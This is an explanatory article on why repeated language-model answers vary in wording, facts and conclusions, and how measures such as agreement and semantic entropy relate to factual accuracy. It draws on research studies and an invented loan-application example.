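# Variation and factual error in repeated language model answers

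## Wording, facts, conclusions and truth in repeated answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. If asked the same question ten times, it will often give ten different replies. Some differences are harmless because only the wording changes. Others matter more, as when replies give different figures, or give the same figures but make opposite recommendations. Replies may also contain false statements. Variation and falsehood are different failures, since a model can word its reply differently every time and state nothing untrue, or repeat the same untrue statement in every reply.

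A run, or sample, is one reply a model gives to a prompt, which is the text a user submits. Repeated runs use the same prompt and settings.

### How one prompt yields many answers

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Given that text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the textbook's simplified four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

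The software still has to pick one token. Most systems sample, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die. "All" comes up most often, but any of the four words can. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and these steps repeat until a special token ends the reply. With these four probabilities, two runs would begin with the same word only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). Each token also affects the probabilities of every later token, so one early difference can make the rest of the two replies differ.

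Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 that each of four equally likely words would have. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Developers seldom use greedy decoding with large models because it produces generic, repetitive text.

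Temperature divides the scores of all candidate words by the same positive number, so it never changes their order. If a false word has the highest score, lowering the temperature makes it come up more often. Temperature affects how much repeated answers vary, but it adds no information about which of them are true.

Users of several models cannot lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error when a request sets a temperature other than the default. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user posted a similar error message that gave the default, 1, as the only allowed value. How much the answers then vary depends on the model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which each prompt in a logic task was sent twice under the same settings.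 The two final answers matched 96.4 percent of the time for GPT-4.1, 93.7 percent for GPT-5 and 64.8 percent for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. These figures do not measure differences in wording.

### Three layers of variation, and the matter of truth

Runs can differ in their wording, their facts or their conclusions, such as a verdict, a rating or a recommendation. Wording variation leaves the meaning unchanged, while semantic variation changes the facts or the conclusion. Conclusion variation occurs when runs contain compatible facts but end in different conclusions.

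Whether variation counts as a fault depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that people want varied output from a brainstorming tool. On questions with a correct answer, they tolerate differences in vocabulary, structure and syntax as long as the meaning stays the same. For example, two programs can be written quite differently without harm if both compute the right result.

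Wording, facts, conclusions and truth are easy to mix up in practice. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave DeepSeek one prompt with 44 questions about one scientific paper, ran it eight times, and scored how similar the answers were in each of the 28 pairs of runs. The average similarity was 0.664 out of a maximum of 1. Descriptive questions, such as which data the paper used, averaged 0.750. The researchers compare this to human reviewers, who also differ over interpretive items in a way they do not over factual ones. That explanation is plausible, but this kind of score can fall when either the wording or the facts change, so the average alone does not show which changed.

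Comparing the runs with each other is enough to find variation in wording, facts and conclusions. A factual error, however, is a conflict between a stated claim and something outside the runs, either the world or a source document that the model received. Detecting one requires a reference answer that someone has established independently of the model. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) defines correctness formally by giving each question a set of correct responses. A run is correct if it belongs to that set, regardless of how similar it is to other runs.

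Some of the literature blurs the distinction between consistency and accuracy. The survey *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues* sensibly leaves accuracy out of its scope because a model can be consistently wrong. Yet it also classes a model that hallucinates (produces plausible but false content) 20 percent of the time on a topic as inconsistent. That follows only if the false answers vary from run to run. If the model gives the same false answers to the same fifth of the questions every time, it is perfectly consistent and wrong about a fifth of the topic. Dhingra likewise treats hallucination as a form of heterogeneity, though hallucination is better described as distance from the truth than as difference between runs.

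Reference answers can be faulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a minority of items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, appear ambiguous or mislabelled. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) treats the answer key as one more set of test answers, so when two models agree with each other but conflict with the key, logic alone cannot show which side is wrong.

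### A loan file in twenty runs

Repeated answers can differ in one layer and agree in another, as an invented case shows. A bank asks a model to summarise a loan application and recommend "approve" or "refuse". According to the file, the applicant takes home $4,200 a month and pays $1,500 in debt repayments. The bank instructs the model to consider only whether the new loan is affordable.

All ten runs report those two figures, but in different words. One writes that the applicant "earns $4,200 a month after tax", and another that "net monthly income stands at $4,200". Six runs recommend approval and four recommend refusal, though none contains a factual error. Repayments take about 36 percent of the applicant's income, which a cautious lender could consider too high even if a generous one would accept it.

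A second model reads the same file ten times. Each time it reports the income as $5,200 and recommends approval, because repayments then appear to take only 29 percent of income. The payslip shows that the second model misstated the income all ten times, but someone who only compared the runs would worry about the first model and trust the second.

The verdict can also have a reference answer if the bank supplies a rule, such as refusing whenever repayments exceed 35 percent of income. Under that rule the right verdict is "refuse", so six of the first model's runs reach the wrong verdict even though all their figures are right. All ten of the second model's verdicts are also wrong, because the model uses the false income in its calculation.

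### What agreement implies about accuracy

For questions with exactly one right answer, a little arithmetic settles what variation can and cannot reveal. Ding defines three quantities over K runs:

- Agreement, C, is the number of runs that give the most common answer, divided by K. Many papers call it self-consistency.
- Sample accuracy, A, is the number of correct runs divided by K.
- Majority correctness, M, is 1 if the most common answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

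If the most common answer is right, the correct runs are exactly the runs that gave it, so A = C. If it is wrong, every correct run must lie among the remaining runs, so A is at most 1 − C. (When C is below one half, a tighter limit applies: the right answer cannot be more frequent than the most common one, so A cannot exceed C either.)

| Agreement C | Sample accuracy if the most common answer is right | Sample accuracy if it is wrong |
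|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | at most 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | at most 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | at most 0.4 |

At C = 0.9, accuracy is either 0.9 or no more than 0.1, and agreement doesn't indicate which. The gap between the two possibilities grows as agreement rises, from at least 0.2 at C = 0.6 to 1 at full agreement.

Even without a reference answer, at least a share 1 − C of the runs must be wrong, because accuracy never exceeds C in either case. If seven runs out of ten give one birth year for a person and three give other years, at least three runs are wrong, whatever the true year is. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes the same asymmetry for two experts who take a test. They cannot both be fully correct if they disagree, but complete agreement does not rule out any assessment of them, from perfect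 to worthless.

The guarantee holds only when there is one right answer. A request to name a prime number below ten has four right answers, so ten runs could split among them without any being wrong. The guarantee also does not cover open matters of judgement. The first model's verdicts on the loan have an agreement of 0.6, but without a policy to apply, the split does not imply any share of errors. Under the 35 percent rule, the most common verdict is wrong and accuracy is 0.4, which equals the ceiling of 1 − C.

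The minimum level of agreement also depends on the form of the question. Ding notes that with four options, C stays near one quarter or above even when a model answers at random. On a competition problem whose answer may be any whole number from 0 to 999, random answers would rarely match, so the same value of C means different things on the two kinds of test.

No other measure of variation can do better than C on a single question, because none of them uses the reference answer. Suppose a payslip shows an income of $4,200, and nine of ten runs give that figure while one gives $5,200. Agreement is 0.9, there are two distinct answers, and 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs match. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely runs spread over different meanings, also has a fixed value. If the payslip had shown $5,200 and the model had produced the same ten runs, accuracy would have been 0.1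 instead of 0.9, but every measure of variation would have had the same value.

Corrada-Emmanuel reaches the same point by counting. In a ten-question test where each answer is either "a" or "b", there are 286 possible combinations of how many answers in the key are "a" and "b" and how many of each the test taker gets right. Knowing that the test taker answered "a" four times and "b" six times reduces these to 35, which include both a perfect score and a score of zero. Agreement may still correlate with accuracy over a large number of questions, but only scoring against reference answers can establish whether it does and how strongly.

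### Stable or variable, right or wrong

Stability and correctness therefore need separate axes. A stable answer has the same meaning in all sampled runs. If it is wrong, it is a stable error, known in much of the literature as a self-consistent error. A variable answer goes in the correct or incorrect column depending on whether most of its runs are correct.

| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
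|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Every run is right: A = 1 | Stable error, every run is wrong: A = 0 |
| **Variable** | Some runs stray from the right answer: A = C, below 1 | Right answers are a minority or absent: A is at most 1 − C |

The grid applies to one claim at a time. In the loan case, the first model's income figure is stable and right but its verdict is variable, while the second model's income figure is a stable error. Whether an answer looks stable also depends on the number of runs. An answer that differs in 5 percent of runs still has about a 60 percent chance of looking stable in a sample of ten.

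In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 contracts with one statement about each, and asked whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. Lawyers and researchers already had reference labels for these contracts from an existing dataset. In one part of the study, each model received the same request twelve times per contract. The counts for three language models were as follows.

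| Model | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Variable | Sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 25 | 5 | 0 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 22 | 2 | 6 | 81.7% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash never changed an answer and was wrong on one contract in six. GPT-5.6-Terra varied the most and had the fewest stable errors. The three models were almost equally accurate, and thirty contracts are too few to rank them, but their errors clearly divide differently between the cells. On 93 further contracts, where the twelve requests also varied in layout, 86 percent of Gemini-3.5-Flash's unanimous answers were correct, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra and 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The remaining unanimous answers were stable errors.

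The effect of taking a majority vote over many runs also depends on the cell. If an answer is variable, the vote raises accuracy from C to 1 when the most common version is right, but discards any correct runs when that version is wrong. If the answer is stable, the vote changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that these effects largely cancelled out in their trial with identical requests, where voting over three runs changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for every model tested.

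## Why wording and conclusions change while the facts stay the same

### Sampling and early word choices

At many points in a reply, several words would work equally well. A model summarising the loan file might give "earns", "receives" and "takes home" similar probabilities, and over enough runs sampling will produce all three. If the model picks "earns", it needs to add "after tax" later in the sentence, which "takes home" already implies. But the income figure appears in the prompt, so the model will usually give "4,200" nearly all the probability however the sentence began. A reply with twenty places where two wordings are equally likely has more than a million versions, and all of them can report the same income.

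Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested whether changing a single token can change a reply's final answer as well as its wording. They took one complete reply, replaced each token in turn with alternatives to which the model had given a high enough probability, and sampled new continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The researchers expected most swaps to change only surface features, but they also found many "forking tokens", after which the final answer shifted. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the most likely answer abruptly became Mia Sara, which is wrong. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

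Newer work supports this. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples in which the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solves a school maths problem. In one, the model's top choice after "There are 4 friends" was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the child whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead, counted that child and reached the right answer. Three chosen examples cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that sampling among plausible tokens can affect whether an answer is right. Much depends on where the choice falls, because a different sign in an equation usually changes the result, while a synonym in a loan summary does not. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch a solution. On problems from a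 2024 mathematics competition, 83 percent of those points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

Replies can differ even at temperature zero, where no sampling takes place. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

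A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers when it multiplies the model's large tables of numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at different times of day. The arithmetic itself involves no chance. In one test, the same multiplication repeated a thousand times on the same data gave results that matched to the last bit. The scores vary because batch size depends on other users' requests, which a user can't control.

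These tiny differences change the model's choice only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's next-token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19 percent) changed. The top two scores were within 0.05 of each other in all 62, but in only 1,405 of the choices overall. With 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, no choice changed.

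If each token had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, a 400-token reply would have about a 53 percent chance of containing at least one change, and everything after that change could differ too. In a separate test on school maths problems, 53.8 percent of solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions. Penalising narrow gaps between the top two scores during training reduced this to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

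Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a large model, Qwen3-235B, by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The post does not compare the facts in the roughly 900 tokens that followed. Comparing whole texts would give an agreement rate of 7.8 percent, even though every completion gave the same birthday and city.

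When the company switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes a compromise that stores the model in 16-bit numbers but calculates in 32-bit ones.

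Rounding can also change the content of an answer. The tairc newsletter article *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* reports that Berk Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings meant to remove randomness, and saw accuracy vary by up to 15 percent between runs. It also reports that Yuan et al. found accuracy differences of up to 9 percent in one configuration. When accuracy changes, some answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Rounding also has some effect when sampling is on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it barely alters token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

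### Opposite verdicts from the same evidence

Sampling and rounding explain how two runs differ, but not why a small difference can reverse a verdict. Reversals should be most likely when the evidence supports both sides about equally. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built a test from 500 such cases, all US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented, typically from a panel of three. They had OpenAI's o1 model turn each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and told it to change the names, make the two sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won.

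The researchers then put every question to three models 20 times at temperature zero, asking which party should prevail, for a total of 10,000 runs per model. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 runs included both verdicts.

| Model | Questions with both verdicts | Share of the 500 | Runs that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
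| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These models are from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24, about twice as many as chance would produce, so a close case for one model was often an easy one for another. The researchers also tested o1, which always runs at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14.

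A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which one model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them; the runs had given the arguments or interests different weight. In one case, two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme challenged a Colorado rule that barred people from using criminal justice records to find customers. The runs differed largely over whether the restriction went further than the state's purpose required, and those that found it did struck the rule down. Gemini 1.5 Pro upheld the rule in ten runs and struck it down in ten. The review is good evidence that conclusions can vary without an error in the reasoning, though the paper doesn't say how many pairs the expert read, and a second expert might have been stricter.

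Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a model of decisions that would account for such splits. They tested it on kidney disease screening, a party game with hidden roles and predictions about social science experiments, not on law. For each case they infer a number z between 0 and 1, which they call the language model's degree of belief that some statement is true. The chance that it acts on the statement follows

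log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants a and b set where the threshold lies and how sharp it is. Suppose the threshold is at 0.5. If b is 2, a case with z = 0.52 produces "yes" in 54 percent of runs, and one with z = 0.9 does so in 99 percent. If b is 10, the close case already produces "yes" in 69 percent. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come nearer to a clean threshold. If this carries over to legal questions, better models will still give split verdicts, but only on closer cases.

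Whether the legal splits are harmless depends on the task. When a model gives both verdicts in a case, one of them contradicts the court's decision, and that verdict is an error if the task is to predict the decision. But the prompt asked which party *should* prevail, and on that question a federal judge had sided with the losing party. The text also gave the models little basis for finding the court's answer, since o1 had been instructed to make the sides equally strong and the court had seen the full record.

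The agreement figures support this reply. The paper gives each a margin of error of about one percentage point and concludes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than chance. But that margin assumes all 10,000 runs are independent, and the 20 runs on each question largely repeat each other. If the effective sample is the 500 questions, the margin is about four points, and all three models are hard to distinguish from chance.

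If disagreement with the court counts as error, variation is also not the main problem, because most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors are among its stable answers. Claude contradicted the court in about 4,711 runs. At most 1,007 of these came from its 53 unstable questions, because at least one of the 20 runs on each must have agreed with the court. The rest, at least 3,700 or so, came from questions on which all 20 runs gave the same verdict, so every run contradicted the court on at least 185 questions.

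### Discretionary choices in data analysis

Data analysis leaves room for judgement at every step, and the choices often stay hidden in the code. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to calculate the reappointment rate for each government department and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They used two prompt styles and four temperature settings, with ten runs per model for each combination, for 480 runs in all.

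Most completed runs found no statistically significant relationship, as a human analyst had. But the estimated slope varied in size and sign, and a few runs had results that could have led a reader to report a significant effect. Even at temperature zero, some estimates supported different conclusions. The estimates formed clusters, which suggests that the runs analyzed the data in a handful of distinct ways.

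The researchers trace the differences mainly to data preparation. They do not say which causes were mistakes and which were defensible choices, but a reader could work this out from their description of the prompts.

| Cause of the difference | What the prompt asked for | Mistake or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of the yearly files | Combine the files | Mistake |
| Looking for input in the wrong place | Read a named file | Mistake, which stops the run |
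| Ordering records differently before looking for repeats | Sort by name, position, organisation, year and reappointment status | Mistake, unless it concerns something left open, such as where blanks go |
| Working out the year differently | Add a year column | Choice if the script uses the start date instead of the year in the file name; mistake if it misreads either |
| Keeping or dropping records with no organisation | Allow blanks, with no rule for grouping them | Choice |

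About 56 of the records, or 1.5 percent, have no organisation. A run that keeps them will produce different figures from a run that drops them, and both sets of figures can be correct for the records used. They conflict only if the answers don't specify which records were included. If a run skips a file but its result is described as covering all twelve years, that description is false.

Another choice in the prompt, how to identify reappointments, may matter more. Under the prompt's rule, a record was a reappointment if the same person, position and organisation had appeared before. The prompt had no instruction for the 874 records that the source data already marked as reappointments. A script that overwrites those marks will count fewer reappointments, because it can treat someone first appointed before 2013 as new. Where the models' rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly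 always lower. This fits the explanation, but Cui and Alexander do not test it.

Human analysts differ in similar ways. Cui and Alexander cite a project in which 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Cui and Alexander therefore caution that a result that differs from the human analyst's is not necessarily wrong. Their study covers one task and one dataset, and it did not let the models inspect their results and correct the code, which an agent would normally do.

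### Questions with several correct answers

Some questions have several correct answers, though less obviously than the earlier request for a prime number below ten. Dhingra gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden held the office until 20 January and Donald Trump from then on. A run that names Biden and a run that names Trump state different but compatible facts, since each is true of part of the year. Grading against an answer key that lists only Trump would wrongly count every run that names Biden as an error.

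Here a stable answer can be worse than a variable one. A model that names Trump in every run is perfectly consistent, but its answers leave out the first 19 days of the year. Dhingra describes two ways to cover the possibilities, either giving different answers in separate runs or giving them all in one reply. The second is more useful to someone who asks only once. A reply that names both presidents and the date of the handover is complete, and it can also be the same in every run.

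Questions can also leave the level of detail open, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. Ambiguity explains different answers only if they can all be true under some reasonable reading of the question, and two different birth years for Feynman could not both be true.

### Model judges and identical requests

Developers often use one model to judge another's output and rely on its verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) asked six low-cost models whether counsellors in support conversations had followed rules such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. The models could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable". Han and Kim sent each request three times for 36 short conversations written to be borderline.

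Fleiss' kappa measures agreement after correcting for matches expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For agreement between a judge's own repeated answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.97, GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.74, and the other four models scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The judges were thus fairly consistent with themselves. They were less consistent with each other. On a similar scale, pairs of models from different companies averaged 0.69 with rules written in Korean and 0.75 with rules in English.

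The researchers also reworded each rule without changing its meaning, for example by turning "the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn" into a ban on finishing that turn without a summary. The models' verdicts differed between two versions of a rule in 11 to 15 percent of cases. Some of those differences must be ordinary run-to-run variation, since identical requests also sometimes got different verdicts. But a conversation cannot meet one rule and violate another with the same meaning, so whenever the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong.

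One of these errors shows that a verdict can be indefensible even when the facts are correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a conversation in which the counsellor summarised at the end. Given the Korean ban on finishing without a summary, it returned "violated" and gave the summary as its reason. It had the facts right but applied the rule backwards. In the legal study, the expert could follow the reasoning to either verdict, but no sound reasoning leads from a summary to a breach of a rule that requires one. Telling the two situations apart requires checking the step from the facts to the verdict.

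### When conclusion variation is itself a fault

A recommendation can be defensible on its own but unfair when compared with another. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications to the bank in the earlier example, where the first model recommends approval in 60 percent of runs. The chance that one gets "approve" and the other "refuse" is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. If the bank has no fixed rule, neither recommendation is an error, but any reason the bank gives for the refusal applies equally to the approved applicant.

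Inconsistent conclusions matter wherever an institution owes people equal treatment under a common standard, as in court rulings, benefit claims, exam marking and lending. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child custody question by tossing a coin. Either outcome might have been reasonable, yet the state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench. Random variation also gives an advantage to people who can resubmit a request. If a model rules for a party in 40 percent of runs, a party that can submit the same request five times has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one favourable verdict.

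Human decision-makers are inconsistent too. A two-to-one court ruling, for example, might have gone the other way before a different panel of judges. It is therefore unreasonable to expect perfect consistency from a model, but inconsistency is still a problem, and legal systems try to correct it. Under the US Supreme Court's rules, one of its important roles is to resolve conflicts in federal law.

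Majority voting and deterministic software have limited effect. A majority vote over eleven runs would reduce the chance of opposite outcomes for the two loan applicants only from 48 to 37 percent. Deterministic software would reduce it to zero for files that match character for character, but real applicants in the same position rarely submit the same text. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.95 on repeated requests but still changed its verdict on 8 percent of the Korean rule pairs that had the same meaning. A clear rule, such as the 35 percent limit on repayments, helps more because it gives cases that are alike one right answer, which the bank can check.

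Varied conclusions can be useful where nobody is owed equal treatment. A lawyer preparing a case benefits from seeing how a reasonable reader might decide against the client, and a manager choosing between two strategies may want the best argument for each. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in general. That position is too broad for lending or the courts, but fixed outputs have a drawback even there. If a bank's software returns "approve" for a file every time, the loan officer never learns that, without fixed outputs, it would have refused the same file in four of ten runs, and that the file might deserve a second look.

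## How variation in meaning is measured

Measuring agreement requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Exact matching works for multiple-choice letters and bare numbers, but it treats "earns $4,200 a month after tax" and "net monthly income stands at $4,200" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread across the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and most later methods work the same way.

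### Semantic entropy step by step

The simplest version needs only the text of the replies:

1. Draw K runs, often ten, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. Put the first run in a group of its own. Compare each later run with one member of every existing group, using a language inference model. This is a small model that judges whether one text entails another (if the one is true, the other must be), contradicts it or does neither.
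3. Add the run to a group if the run and the group's member entail each other. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Divide the size of each group by K to get its share, p.
5. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where Σ adds up the terms for all groups.

The inference model receives the question along with each answer because an answer such as "Paris" states nothing on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Comparing each answer with only one member of a group reduces the number of comparisons. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but grouping them takes only nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning. This shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

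With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. H is 0 when all runs share one meaning and ln K when every run has a different meaning, which is 2.30 for ten runs. The table below applies the formula to the applicant's income, which is $4,200 in the loan file. String entropy uses the same formula but groups two runs together only if their wording is identical.

| Ten runs | String entropy | Groups by meaning | Semantic entropy |
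|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different sentences, all giving $4,200 | 2.30 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten different sentences: seven give $4,200, two $5,200, one $4,800 | 2.30 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| The same sentence ten times, giving $5,200 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, their semantic entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. Semantic entropy distinguishes ten paraphrases of one figure from answers that give different figures, which string entropy cannot do. But it is 0 for a model that always gives the same false income, as it is for one that always gives the true income.

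Unlike agreement, semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 have the same agreement (0.7) as ten split into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but their entropies are 0.80 and 0.94 nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which turn 0.80 nats into 1.16 bits, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the base is the same.

Researchers who can see token probabilities can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting runs. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings. However, a long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because it contains more tokens. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, though this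 has little theoretical support.

Later methods change the formula or replace the groups. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, use −ln Σ p², where Σ p² is the chance that two randomly drawn runs have the same meaning. They also review methods that rate how similar each pair of answers is, instead of only whether they match, and note that these methods still depend on how well the software compares answers.

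### The first detectors

Researchers developed these measures mainly to detect errors, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it is wrong. They usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the distinct meanings did nearly as well on trivia (0.79) but worse on the passage questions (0.66). The model's answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right.

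A month later, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea to longer texts. Their method takes one main reply, draws 20 more from the same prompt and checks every sentence of the main reply against them. They tried five kinds of check:

- how closely the sentence resembles the most similar sentence in each extra reply;
- whether multiple-choice questions based on the sentence get the same answers from the extra replies;
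- how common the sentence's words are across all the replies;
- how likely an inference model thinks it is that each extra reply contradicts the sentence;
- whether a large language model, given an extra reply, says that it supports the sentence.

In the last version, a "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, so a sentence scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 replies do not support it.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, containing 1,908 sentences labelled by human annotators. About 73 percent of the sentences contained something false, far more than a current model would produce on well-known people. SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences better than methods based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. It assumes that facts a model has learned recur across samples while invented ones vary, which is wrong when the model has learned something false.

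*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) covers only "confabulations", which are errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that their method "does not guarantee factuality".

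Across 30 combinations of open models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on labelled answers averaged 0.687. These figures include every wrong answer, even the repeated errors that the method cannot detect, so they understate how well it finds arbitrary ones. However, the researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. The results therefore apply to recall from memory and may not carry over to tasks such as summarising a loan file.

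### Rankings in 2026 benchmarks

Semantic entropy has done less well in recent comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models, with five extra runs per question for the methods that need them. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Evidence used | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
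|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several runs, grouped by meaning | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | One answer checked against other runs | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal states, with labelled examples | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

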